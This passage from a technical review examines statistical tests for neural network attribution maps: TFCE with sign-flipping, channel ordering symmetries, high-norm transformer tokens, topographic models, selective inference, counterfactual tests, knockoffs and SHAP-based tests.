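Grad-CAM maps have the opposite problem: neighbouring pixels have similar values even when the network provides no evidence that they should. Three of the eight networks in Nishankar and colleagues' comparison end in a 7 by 7 grid, which Grad-CAM enlarges to 224 by 224. Each cell becomes a block of 1,024 pixels (32 by 32), and the edges of these blocks were visible in the finished maps.

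The enlargement does not affect the error rate, but it makes the apparent resolution misleading. Suppose only one cell in the middle of the grid has a real effect. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method of enlargement, gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. The active cell therefore contributes to a square of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 pixels, which is four times the cell's own area. The true average in the enlarged map is above zero at all of these pixels, so a perfect test could report them all without a statistical error, even though three quarters of them lie outside the active cell.

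Lower bounds on the true discovery proportion don't fix this. A bound of 90% would mean that at least 90% of the pixels in a region have a positive average in the enlarged map, but we could infer little from that about where the network's evidence was.

The better approach is to test the 49 original cells and enlarge the result only for display. With so few sites, the ordinary maximum-statistic correction is not very strict. Even the Bonferroni correction sets the p-value threshold at about 0.001. The maximum-statistic correction also has strong control, so the analyst can claim an effect in a particular cell. TFCE could be more sensitive to an effect that covered several cells, but it would not support that claim.

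Other attribution methods also make neighbouring pixels' values similar because of how they compute them. LIME assigns one value to each "superpixel", a patch of similar pixels, and occlusion covers a whole window at a time. Nishankar and colleagues warn that a common measure of how concentrated a map is depends partly on the map's native resolution. Cluster size does too, so an analyst should compare two methods' grids before concluding that one finds larger regions than the other.

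A concentrated saliency map can still be inaccurate. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell inside the object's exact outline, and found that no method placed more than 60% there, compared with 18% for a random map. Some of the same maps scored perfectly on a test that checks only whether the highest point is inside the object's bounding box.

### Channels have no natural order

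Each site in a convolutional layer has a row, a column and a channel. The row and column correspond to a place in the picture. The channel is only an index, so two channels with adjacent numbers have no more in common than any other two.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the reason as an equation. In a layer with *N* units, unit *j* has incoming weights **w***ⱼ*, a bias *bⱼ* and outgoing weights **a***ⱼ*. For an input **x** and an activation function σ, the layer contributes

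**a**₁ σ(**w**₁ · **x** + *b*₁) + **a**₂ σ(**w**₂ · **x** + *b*₂) + … + **a***_N* σ(**w***_N* · **x** + *b_N*)

to the next layer. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. If the units are reordered and their incoming and outgoing weights move with them, the network computes exactly the same function. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) proves the same for the channels of convolutional layers. A layer with *N* channels has *N*! equivalent orders, and for 512 channels that number has 1,167 digits.

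TFCE scores computed along the channel index change with the order of the channels. Suppose four of eight channels have t-values of 2.5 and the other four have t-values of zero. If the four active channels are next to one another, they form a cluster and each scores √4 × 5.2 = 10.4. If active and inactive channels alternate, each active one scores 5.2, even though the network is the same. With *E* = 2, the exponent that theory gives for a single row, the scores are 83.3 and 5.2. For any fixed order, the test still has the right error rate when there are no effects, but which channels are significant depends partly on how they happen to be numbered.

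The solution is to use neighbours only within each feature map and to correct for multiple tests across all of them:

1. Choose a comparison in which zero is meaningful, such as the difference in activation between two versions of each picture. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so testing raw activations against zero would repeat the problem with absolute attributions.
2. Compute a t-value at every position in every channel. For 512 channels of 14 by 14, this gives 100,352 sites.
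3. Run TFCE separately on each feature map, so that no cluster crosses from one channel to another.
4. For each round of sign flips, toss one coin per input and apply it to all the channels of that input together. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and record the largest score in any channel.
5. Compare every real score with these maxima.

Reordering the channels now only reorders the results, so the maximum and the p-values stay the same. The t-values in step 2 are needed for a second reason. ReLU activations set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, so in networks that use them, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's function. This rescaling makes the unit's activations ten times as large but leaves their t-values unchanged.

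Testing every channel raises the limit a site must exceed to be significant. With a Bonferroni correction and normally distributed noise, a site would need a z-score of about 3.5 if one 14 by 14 feature map were tested, and about 4.9 if all 512 were. The permutation limits would be lower, but they would also rise with the number of channels. An analyst interested in a few channels should therefore name them in advance. Channels with smoother noise will also produce more of the maxima, as smooth areas do in brain maps, and the same two-pass correction applies.

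Units in a fully connected layer are not arranged in rows and columns, and *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) describes them as having "no inherent ordering". TFCE relies on signal shared between neighbours, and these units have no meaningful neighbours, so the ordinary maximum-statistic test is the natural choice.

### Transformer tokens that lose their place

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each as a token, a long list of numbers. The tokens keep their places in a grid from layer to layer, but every layer also mixes information between distant tokens, and some tokens stop describing their own patch. This makes the grid less suited to TFCE than it looks.

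Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the tokens in DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, had norms (a measure of overall size) roughly ten times as high as the rest. These tokens appeared mostly in plain background, in patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to read information from single tokens. These models identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from a normal token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were much better for recognising the whole image, with 79.1% accuracy on a set of aircraft photographs, compared with 17.1% for normal tokens. They conclude that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the entire image.

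A significant site at one of these tokens would therefore not show that the patch beneath it matters. The tokens can also hide real effects elsewhere. Suppose a site's values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 over 100 pictures, which gives a t-value of 5. If a high-norm token appears there in 2% of the pictures and produces a value of +20 or −20 at random, the t-value falls to about 1.6. If this happens at every position in a region, t-values fall throughout the region and TFCE has little signal to combine.

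The problem differs between models. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed Darcet and colleagues' main result for the largest DINOv2 model, where position accuracy was 45.5% for normal tokens and 7.6% for high-norm ones. They also found high-norm tokens in several smaller models, although Darcet and colleagues had linked these tokens mainly to large models. In one DINOv2 model, the attention map had a strong artefact at a token with an ordinary norm, so checking norms alone can miss the problem.

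In Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, the high-norm tokens formed clusters on coherent parts of the picture. In another design, PVT, a linear model could identify the position of a high-norm token every time, possibly because these tokens always occur in the same place. If so, a test could report that place as significant whatever the pictures showed.

Darcet and colleagues train the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not belong to any patch, and the high-norm patch tokens disappear. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by finding the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and editing their activations. If the analyst must leave the model unchanged, ranking the sites within each picture limits how much a single extreme value can affect the average. None of these steps guarantees that the remaining tokens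 describe only their own patches.

Attribution maps can also fail to match where things are in the image. Nishankar and colleagues found that, on one transformer with a simplified form of attention, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the box around the object only 55% of the time, less than the 61% expected for a random point. The maps often highlighted corners and background.

### Edges, lettering and texture

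A network may recognise an object by a thin outline, a few letters or a texture spread across the picture. A cluster's shape doesn't affect its TFCE scores, so an unbroken line of 16 pixels gets the same scores as a 4 by 4 block of the same height. But lines are much easier to break. If each pixel has only 4 neighbours, a diagonal line counts as a row of isolated pixels, and each scores 5.2 instead of 20.8. Counting pixels that touch at a corner as neighbours restores the higher score.

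One weak pixel can also cut a line in two. Suppose a line has 17 pixels, all at height 2.5 except the middle one, which is at 1.0. At thresholds above 1.0, the line splits into two clusters of eight, and each strong pixel scores 15.2. In a compact region of 17 pixels with one equally weak pixel, the other 16 stay connected around it and each scores 20.9.

Smoothing increases the difference. Suppose the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and the analyst replaces each value with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it, before computing t-values. The averaging divides the noise by three. What happens to the signal depends on its shape:

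| Shape of the signal | t-value before smoothing | Share of signal kept | t-value after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a wide block | 2.5 | All | 7.5 |
| On a line one pixel wide | 2.5 | One third | 2.5 |
| At an isolated pixel | 2.5 | One ninth | 0.8 |

An analyst who smooths maps before running TFCE has therefore favoured broad regions twice.

Nobody knows in general how much of a network's evidence is thin or scattered. Kim and colleagues list an earlier hypothesis that noisy saliency maps are accurate and that networks use pixels scattered seemingly at random. Their experiment with random patches shows that this can't explain all the noise, but they add that some of the noise may still be relevant. When they kept just the strongest attributions for pictures of a cabbage butterfly, only the small, separate spots on its wings remained.

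If the evidence is scattered within a known area, adding up the attributions there works better than looking for clusters. Suppose 16 of the 64 pixels in a region have a t-value of 2.5 and no two of them touch. If the noise is equal and independent across pixels, the t-value for the region's total is 2.5 × 16 ÷ √64 = 5. In a region of 256 pixels, the same 16 would give only 2.5, so the analyst needs a fairly good idea of where to look. Hofmann and colleagues' later study of brain regions used such totals.

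### Networks whose units have positions

Aligned medical images are the most favourable case for TFCE, provided the attribution method doesn't create the contiguity itself. Time series also suit TFCE because adjacent time points tend to share signal, but they too need alignment, for example to the start of a sound. The cluster depth test also works on time series and gives a stronger guarantee than TFCE.

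Researchers can also train networks so that neighbouring units do similar things, as they often do in the brain. Such networks are called topographic. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, built a small language model with 784 units in each layer, placed on a 28 by 28 grid. They assigned the positions at random before training, differently for each layer. During training, the model had to predict the next word while keeping a second quantity low:

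spatial loss = ½ × (1 − corr(*r*, *d*))

Here *r* contains the correlation between each pair of units, and *d* contains the inverse of the distance between them. The loss is zero if *r* and *d* are perfectly positively correlated, and 0.5 if they are uncorrelated. Rathi and colleagues computed it on small neighbourhoods of the grid to encourage local similarity.

They then compared the model's responses to nouns and verbs, computing one t-value for each unit. They measured the clustering of these values with Moran's *I*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neighbours have similar values. It was 0.48 for TopoLM and 0.11 for an otherwise identical model trained without the spatial loss. Moran's *I* was 0.80 for concrete nouns and verbs but 0.23 for abstract ones, so the clustering does not simply reflect a general similarity between neighbours.

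The same study shows that smoothing can easily make such structure appear where there is none. Rathi and colleagues blurred the activations to mimic the coarse resolution of brain scans, then repeated the noun and verb comparison. Moran's *I* rose to 0.81 for TopoLM, but it also rose from 0.11 to 0.60 for the ordinary model, whose units had no meaningful positions. An analyst who saw only the blurred maps could conclude that both models were spatially organised.

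Clustering doesn't guarantee signal either. Rathi and colleagues also tested a version of *Topoformer* (2025), which creates topography by limiting which units can connect. Before blurring, its noun and verb map had a Moran's *I* of 0.66, higher than TopoLM's, but only 10.6% of its units were significant, and none were significant for a second set of nouns and verbs. Training had made neighbouring units similar in their noise as well as their signal, which makes large clusters common by chance. TFCE with permutation would account for this, because the permuted maps would contain large clusters too.

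To find units that respond to language, Rathi and colleagues compared 160 sentences with 160 strings of nonsense words. They tested every unit, controlled the FDR at 5%, grouped the significant units into clusters and discarded clusters with fewer than ten units. The FDR guarantee applies to the whole set of significant units, so it no longer strictly holds once some are discarded. TFCE would suit this comparison well. The analyst would shuffle the labels "sentence" and "nonsense", define neighbours only within each of the 24 grids, and take the maximum TFCE score over all 18,816 units.

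Researchers built topographic networks for images before they tried language. Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, applied one method to both image classifiers and language models. In the convolutional classifiers, they arranged each layer's channels on a flat sheet and trained the network so that the sheet of weights resembled a blurred copy of itself. Channels in these networks have meaningful neighbours, so the objection to clustering across them does not apply. Accuracy fell slightly with a weak spatial loss, but by 25% with the strongest one they tried on ResNet-18.

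Retraining a model as a topographic network produces a different network. An engineer who needs to understand an existing model therefore can't assume that findings from a topographic version, such as TopoLM, also apply to the original.

### Neighbours from a graph or from correlations

For an existing network, an analyst can still give TFCE a different list of neighbours. Deb and colleagues mention arranging a trained network's units on a map so that similar ones are close together, which doesn't change the network's function. A graph that links channels with similar weights would serve the same purpose. Because this graph depends only on the weights, the analyst can finalise it before seeing any test inputs.

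*Preserving Harmonic Structure in FPVS‐Oddball* solved a closely related problem with EEG data. The brain's response to a flickering picture appears at several multiples of the flicker rate, called harmonics. As with channels, consecutive harmonics are not natural neighbours. The researchers treated all the harmonics at one electrode as neighbours and kept the usual links between nearby electrodes. With 19 participants and 11 harmonics, this method found two clusters where real objects produced a stronger response than meaningless shapes, while a test on the average over harmonics found nothing significant.

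Extra neighbours also make chance clusters larger. In that study, the significance limit rose with each harmonic the researchers included. Linking every position to the same position in 511 other channels would have a far greater effect. The researchers also note that using TFCE would require deciding how much to count support from a neighbouring electrode relative to support from another harmonic. The same choice would arise for positions and channels.

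An analyst who uses correlation to define neighbours has to keep it separate from the effect being tested. Suppose there are 100 channels with no effects, and the analyst links every pair whose t-values are both above 1. About 16 channels will pass by chance, and together they form one large cluster. In a typical flipped map, only two or three of those 16 will be above 1, so the same links produce much smaller clusters, and the real map looks exceptional because its own t-values determined the links.

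The safest course is to define the neighbours on separate inputs. The analyst can reuse the same inputs if the permutations leave the neighbourhoods unchanged. In a comparison of two groups, correlations computed over all the inputs, ignoring the labels, stay the same however the labels are shuffled. With sign-flipping, the average product of two sites' values stays the same. If the sites have values of 3 and 2 for some input, their product is 6, and flipping the input gives −3 × −2, which is also 6. An ordinary correlation subtracts each site's mean, which flipping changes, so the analyst would have to recompute the neighbourhoods in every round.

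Even when the test is valid, its results can mislead if the neighbours are poorly chosen. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Two features may be active together because they cover adjacent parts of one continuous concept, or because two separate concepts often occur in the same data. Co-activation alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. If features for "beach" and "sunglasses" are neighbours only because beaches and sunglasses often occur together, a real effect in one can make the other significant through cluster leaking.

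## Other tests that give error guarantees for input regions

TFCE needs many inputs that line up, and it limits errors only loosely around a significant region. Most tests developed for neural networks work on a single input. Their null hypotheses differ from TFCE's and from one another's. Some tests compare the highlighted pixels with normal ones, while others check whether the network's output depends on the highlighted pixels.

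### Testing the region a network highlights

Suppose a network detects brain tumours, and its saliency map highlights one area of a scan. An analyst could compare the area's average brightness with that of the same area in a healthy person's scan. An ordinary test would give a far too small p-value, because the network selected the area using the same pixel values that the test uses.

For example, suppose a scan has 256 pixels of pure standard normal noise, and a network highlights the brightest 10%. Those 26 pixels have an expected average of about 1.75, while the same pixels in a second noise image average about zero. The ordinary test gives a false positive, with a z-score of about 6.3 and a p-value below one in a billion. TFCE avoids this problem because the analyst searches every flipped map for its highest score, so the comparison accounts for the search.

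Selective inference corrects the p-value by comparing the real image only with images in which the network would have highlighted the same region. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, applied it to saliency maps from convolutional networks. They model each image as an unknown signal plus independent, normally distributed noise with a known variance, and they test two null hypotheses:

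- **Mean null:** the signal has the same average over the region in the two images.
- **Global null:** the signal is the same at every pixel of the region.

If half the region is brighter than in the healthy scan and the other half is darker by the same amount, the mean null is true but the global null is false.

For the mean null, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute *z*, the difference between the two averages, and hold everything else about the two images fixed. This leaves a line of hypothetical image pairs. As *z* rises, the region gets brighter in the patient's scan and darker in the healthy one.
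2. Start at a very low *z* and calculate how far it can rise before any part of the network's calculation changes form.
3. Within that interval, find the values of *z* for which the network highlights exactly the same region.
4. Repeat for the next interval until *z* is very high.
5. Using only the values of *z* that passed, calculate the probability under the null hypothesis of a difference at least as large as the real one. This is the selective p-value.

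Steps 2 and 3 are feasible because many networks are piecewise linear. Convolutions are linear, and ReLU and max-pooling only switch between linear formulas. Each pixel's saliency therefore follows a series of straight segments along the line of images, and solving a linear equation gives the point where a segment crosses the highlighting threshold. If a pixel's saliency is 2*z* − 2 and the threshold is 3, the network highlights the pixel when *z* is at least 2.5.

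Suppose that pixel is in the region, and another pixel would join it if *z* rose above 4. The region stays the same only for *z* between 2.5 and 4. If the observed *z* is 3, in units of its standard error, the ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.003. The selective p-value is the chance that *z* is at least 3 given that it lies between 2.5 and 4, which is 0.21.

The selective p-value falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time under the null hypothesis, even for one small image, as long as the noise model is correct. Miwa and colleagues checked this on 1,000 pairs of pure-noise images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. Unlike the ordinary test, their method kept the false positive rate at 5% for both null hypotheses.

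They also compared its power with two other valid methods. A Bonferroni correction for every region the network could have highlighted found the fewest real signals, because it multiplies the p-value by 2²⁵⁶ for a 256-pixel image. An older form of selective inference also requires every unit in the network to stay in the same state. This discards information, and the older method found fewer real signals than the new one at every signal strength.

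In one scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the selective p-value was 0.78. In a scan with a tumour, the selective p-value was 0.0002. These examples are encouraging, but they don't measure an error rate on real scans. Two healthy brains also differ in anatomy, so a significant difference may not be a tumour.

More fundamentally, the test evaluates the image, and the network only determines which region is tested. A significant result shows that the highlighted tissue differs from the reference, but does not show that the network relied on the difference. A network could also respond to an abnormal texture with normal average brightness, which a test of the mean would not detect.

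### Transformers, graphs and pathology slides

Some later tests compare the highlighted region with the rest of the same image, so they don't need a second image. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) uses this comparison and reduces the computation needed for the search by calculating bounds on the p-value. The search can stop once both bounds are on the same side of 0.05.

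*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to transformers, whose attention scores are not piecewise linear. They check a grid of *z* values instead and adjust the spacing as they go. If a pixel's attention score is 0.7, the threshold is 0.6 and the score can change by at most 1 per unit of *z*, the score can't cross the threshold before *z* has moved by 0.1, so the search can skip that far. The p-value approaches its exact value as the grid gets finer. In practice, they have to estimate how fast the scores can change, and they acknowledge that their rules for this may not suit every transformer.

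The method controlled the false positive rate in simulations with four image sizes and four transformer sizes, but a permutation test on single images did not. The permutation test's failure isn't evidence against TFCE, whose units are whole maps from many inputs. On a brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.000 and the selective p-value was 0.801.

Comparing a region with the rest of its image makes sense when the background is uniform. In a photograph, a dog and the lawn around it almost never have exactly the same average brightness, so the null hypothesis that they do is almost always false, regardless of what the network does. Shiraishi and colleagues note that analysts could filter the image first and test a feature other than brightness.

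In *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) applied their test to EEG recordings, which researchers already analyse with TFCE. They divided one second of data from 28 sensors into ten time segments, giving 280 sites, and linked sites from neighbouring sensors or consecutive segments. The graph network uses these links, but the test itself doesn't give a site more weight because of its neighbours. It compares average voltage between sites with saliency above 0.7 and sites with saliency of 0.3 or less.

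In simulations, the test's false positive rate was 5%, and it stayed close to that when the noise was not normally distributed. On real recordings, the p-values were small in the example with a known brain response and large in the one without. (A sentence in the paper's results mistakenly swaps these.) Larger networks and larger data require more computation because both add segments to search.

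The newest application is to pathology slides, which are so large that networks process them as thousands of small patches. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) compares each high-attention patch with a similar patch of normal tissue. The data determine both choices, so the p-value has to account for both. For instance, choosing the most similar normal tissue tends to make the difference look smaller. The test controlled its error rate on synthetic data and on images built from handwritten digits.

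Other work has generalized the approach. *Statistical Test for Diffusion-Based Anomaly Localization via Selective Inference* (2024) covers abnormal regions found by an image-generating model, and *si4onnx* (2025) is a Python package for deep networks. Two papers from 2026, *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* and *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, apply selective inference to feature selection.

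### Replacing part of the input

An analyst can test the network itself by changing part of the input and measuring the effect on the output. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019) replaces a region with a counterfactual, meaning plausible content that carries no information about the answer. For photographs, the replacement comes from an inpainting model, which fills a gap to match its surroundings.

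Their null hypothesis is that the real output is no higher than the outputs the network tends to give with such replacements. They did not use the standard statistical definition, conditional independence, under which a feature is unimportant if it adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. That definition would make nearly every pixel important, because a network's output is an exact function of its inputs and changing any input changes the output at least slightly.

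Their first method, the Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT), has a proven guarantee:

1. Record the network's output for the real input.
2. Replace one region with a random counterfactual and record the new output. Do this *K* times.
3. Calculate the region's p-value as in the comparison with untrained networks: (1 + *b*) ÷ (*K* + 1), where *b* is the number of new outputs at least as high as the real one.
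4. Repeat for the other regions and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

This controls the FDR under that procedure's usual conditions on dependence. The guarantee depends on the quality of the counterfactuals, and the analyst must choose the regions without using the network's response to them.

The drawback is the computation required, since each region needs *K* new inputs. A small *K* reduces the computation but limits power. With *K* = 100 and an FDR of 20%, the method can't report any region unless at least 5% of all the regions tested reach the smallest possible p-value.

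### Knockoffs and the one-shot test

The second method, the One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT), needs only one counterfactual per region. Its selection rule comes from the knockoff method, which uses synthetic copies of features as negative controls.

In the standard knockoff method, the analyst generates a copy of every feature without using the labels. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of features and copies unchanged. The analyst then measures how important each original and each copy is for predicting the label, and subtracts the copy's importance from the original's. If a feature adds no information about the label, this difference is as likely to be negative as positive. The analyst can therefore use the number of large negative differences to estimate how many of the large positive ones come from such features.

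The rule is to find the lowest cut *c* for which

(1 + the number of differences at or below −*c*) ÷ (the number at or above *c*) ≤ *q*

where *q* is the FDR the analyst will accept, and to report every feature at or above *c*. Suppose eight features have differences of 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 1, −1 and −2, and *q* is 20%. At a cut of 3, five differences are high enough and none is at or below −3, so the ratio is 1/5 and the rule reports those five. At a cut of 1, the ratio is 3/6, which is too high. Because of the added 1, the method can't report fewer than five features at an FDR of 20%, or fewer than 20 at 5%.

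Knockoffs test the relationship between the inputs and the true label, so their results describe the data even when a network supplies the importance scores. They also have little power for individual pixels, because a pixel adds almost no information about the label once its neighbours are known. In 2019, Nguyen, Chevalier and Thirion addressed this for brain scans by grouping voxels into clusters before creating the knockoff copies.

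In the OSFT, the difference for each region is the network's output on the real input minus its output on the counterfactual. Burns and colleagues prove that the knockoff rule controls the FDR if these differences are independent. Differences within one input are rarely independent, since they all contain the same original output. For several independent inputs with up to *N* regions each, they prove only that the FDR is at most *N* times the chosen level.

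They tested both methods on simulated inputs where they knew which features mattered. One model added a weight whenever both features in a pair were larger than 3 in absolute size. The other was a small neural network. The target FDR was 20%, and these are the results for one-sided tests:

| Model | Features | IRT: false share | IRT: real effects found | OSFT: false share | OSFT: real effects found |
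|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Independent | 0.2% | 39% | 0.6% | 84% |
| Pairs | Correlated | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Network | Independent | 13.9% | 98% | 21.2% | 96% |
| Network | Correlated | 12.9% | 72% | 14.2% | 61% |

The false share stayed below 20% in all but one case, where it was slightly higher. The IRT's low power on the pairs model is probably partly due to using only 100 counterfactuals. When the features were independent, only about 8% of them mattered, and some of those would have missed the minimum p-value by chance.

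The team then applied the OSFT to Inception v3, an image classifier, on 50 photographs in which they had drawn 222 regions by hand. The test selected 72 of these regions, again at a target of 20%. At least one photograph must have had five or more regions, so the proven limit is at least 5 × 20%, or 100%, and only the simulations support the 20% target. The selections were also somewhat unstable. In a similar test with automatically chosen boxes, the sets of boxes selected before and after moving the boxes diagonally by one pixel overlapped by 75% on average.

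A picture of an airship shows how a poor counterfactual can mislead the test. Replacing the airship reduced the network's probability for the right class from 97% to 5%, and replacing a patch of empty sky reduced it to 81%. The OSFT selected both regions. The inpainting model had filled the patch of sky with something unrealistic, so the network was responding to the replacement rather than to the loss of the sky. Burns and colleagues point out that a user can spot this problem by looking at the altered picture.

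Replacing one region at a time can also miss redundant evidence. If a picture contains two impalas and either is enough for the network to recognise the species, replacing just one may hardly change the output.

### Shapley values and conditional independence

One way to handle redundancy is to test a region with different parts of the rest of the image missing. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, does something similar. For a network, it averages the change in output from adding a feature to a subset of the others, over all possible subsets. SHAP is the best-known family of attribution methods based on it.

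A Shapley value has no built-in significance threshold. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, give the example of a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height have values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, and ask which of them a doctor should report. They connect each term in the average to a hypothesis test. For feature *j* and a subset *C* of the other features, the null hypothesis is that the network's output has the same distribution in two situations:

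- The features in *C* and feature *j* keep their real values, and the analyst draws the rest at random.
- Only the features in *C* keep their real values, and the analyst draws the rest, including *j*, at random.

The random values must come from the distribution of the missing features given the features that keep their real values. The test compares one output from the first situation with *K* outputs from the second and calculates the p-value in the same way as the IRT. It controls the false positive rate of each test separately, so an analyst who tests many features still needs a correction for multiple testing.

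Teneggi and colleagues also prove that twice the Shapley-weighted average of a feature's p-values is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the feature matters in no subset. When the network's output lies between 0 and 1 and *K* is large, the expected value of this combined p-value is at most 2 × (1 − the Shapley value). The formula therefore guarantees an expected p-value of 0.05 or less only when the Shapley value is at least 0.975. The patient's weight has a Shapley value of 0.35, so its limit is 2 × (1 − 0.35) = 1.3, which is too high to be informative.

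An experiment on blood samples shows the same limitation. The network detected a type of infected cell, and the features were the four quarters of each picture. When only one quarter contained an infected cell, its Shapley value was about 1 and all eight of its p-values were close to zero. When two quarters contained infected cells, each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. One of these quarters was significant in the four tests where the other was hidden, but not in the four where the other was visible. The separate tests therefore showed that the two quarters were redundant, while the bound based on the Shapley value could not detect an effect.

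The number of tests limits the method to a few large regions. Each of four quarters needs 8 tests, but each of the 49 cells in a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid would need 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. In the blood experiment, the team filled hidden quarters with an average over the training pictures instead of drawing their contents from the correct distribution, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to that experiment.

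The p-value also depends on how much random data the analyst generates, because the test can average the output over *L* random fillings instead of using one. As *L* grows, any positive average effect eventually gets the smallest possible p-value, however tiny the effect is. This is legitimate because the null hypothesis is false, but the p-value means little without the effect size.

### Confidence intervals for attributions

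A confidence interval shows both the size of an attribution and its uncertainty. The interval's meaning depends on whether the uncertainty comes from noise in the input, random sampling inside the attribution method, or the training of the network.

*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduces MeTFA, which adds random noise to one picture many times, computes an attribution map for each noisy copy, and tests whether the median attribution at a pixel is above a chosen threshold. If the median were at the threshold, each copy would have a 50% chance of exceeding it, so if nine of ten copies do, the p-value is 11 ÷ 1,024, or 0.011. By the same reasoning, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest of ten attributions has a 97.9% probability of containing the true median.

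This method works with few copies and any continuous distribution, so it doesn't need the symmetry that sign-flipping requires. But it tests each pixel separately, so a whole map would still need a correction for multiple tests. The result also applies only to that picture and the kind of noise the analyst added.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) estimates a feature's importance from the network's predictions on random groups of features, then uses exact binomial formulas to put bounds on the estimate that account for the random sampling. It divides the allowed error among the features, as a Bonferroni correction does, so the bounds hold for all of them at once. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) instead chooses the altered inputs that should be most informative, and reports narrower 90% intervals than two earlier Bayesian methods. The narrower intervals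 are an improvement only if they still contain the true value 90% of the time.

More computing time reduces this kind of uncertainty towards zero, but it doesn't reduce the differences between networks trained on different data. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) compares its intervals with the variation from retraining the model on random resamples of the data, but it covers decision-tree models, not neural networks. *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. Its method can test gradients or LRP attributions for the whole dataset or for one input, but it gives a Bayesian measure of evidence, not a guaranteed error rate.

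*φ-Table* (2025) fits a simpler regression model to a network's outputs, using only the features that SHAP ranks highly, and reports standard errors, intervals and p-values for its coefficients. All three are calculated as if the features had been fixed in advance. If the same data were used to select the features, the p-values could be too small, which is the problem selective inference was designed to address.

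Even a precise attribution may not show how the network would behave if the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) treats predicting this behavior from attributions alone as a hypothesis test. It proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing. Burns and colleagues' tests avoid this problem because they run the network on the changed input.

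### How the tests compare

| Method | Inputs | What it tests | Region | Uses neighbours? | Error controlled | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFCE with sign-flipping | Many | Network: the average attribution | Found by the test | Yes | Family-wise error rate, weak control | Aligned, independent inputs with symmetric noise |
| Selective inference | One, sometimes with a reference | Data: pixel values in the region | Selected by the network | No | False positive rate for the selected region | Normal noise with known covariance |
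| IRT | One | Network: the change in output | Fixed in advance | No | FDR | Realistic counterfactuals, and independent or positively dependent tests |
| OSFT | One or many | Network: the change in output | Fixed in advance | No | FDR, proven only for independent differences | Realistic counterfactuals |
| Knockoffs | Many | Data: the link between a feature and the label | Fixed in advance | Only if the analyst groups sites | FDR | Known distribution of the inputs |
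| SHAP-XRT | One | Network: the change in output | Fixed in advance | No | False positive rate of each test | Known distribution of the inputs |
| MeTFA | One, with noisy copies | Network: the median attribution | Fixed in advance | No | False positive rate at each site | Noise that represents real conditions |

TFCE across inputs can't be used on a single unaligned photograph, where a counterfactual test is the most direct way to find out whether the network depends on a region. For a large set of aligned scans, TFCE can search the whole map without a list of candidate regions or a model that generates realistic replacements. None of the other tests combines weak evidence from neighbouring sites the way TFCE does.

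### Combining these tests with TFCE

No published study appears to have combined TFCE with any of these methods. The most promising combination would use counterfactual replacements to produce the statistic map, so that the analysis no longer depends on an attribution method:

1. Divide the aligned inputs into the same grid of regions.
2. In each input, replace one region at a time with content drawn to fit the rest of the input, without using the label. Record how much the network's prediction error rises.
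3. Calculate a t-value for each region across the inputs.
4. Run TFCE on the t-values, flipping the signs of each input's whole map of differences.

Step 2 uses the prediction error because changes in the output can cancel out. Suppose a patch is bright in half the inputs and dark in the other half, and the network gives a score of 0.9 for bright and 0.1 for dark. The average score is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 after random replacement because the replacements are also bright half the time. A test based on the average score would therefore find nothing, although the patch completely determines the output. If brightness identifies the correct class, however, the average error rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

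The null hypothesis would be that the region adds no information about the label beyond the rest of the input. Suppressor variables would still count as effects, because they improve the prediction. The sign-flipping would be approximate, since all the differences for one input share the same original error and their joint distribution may be asymmetric. With hundreds of inputs, the approximation should make little difference.

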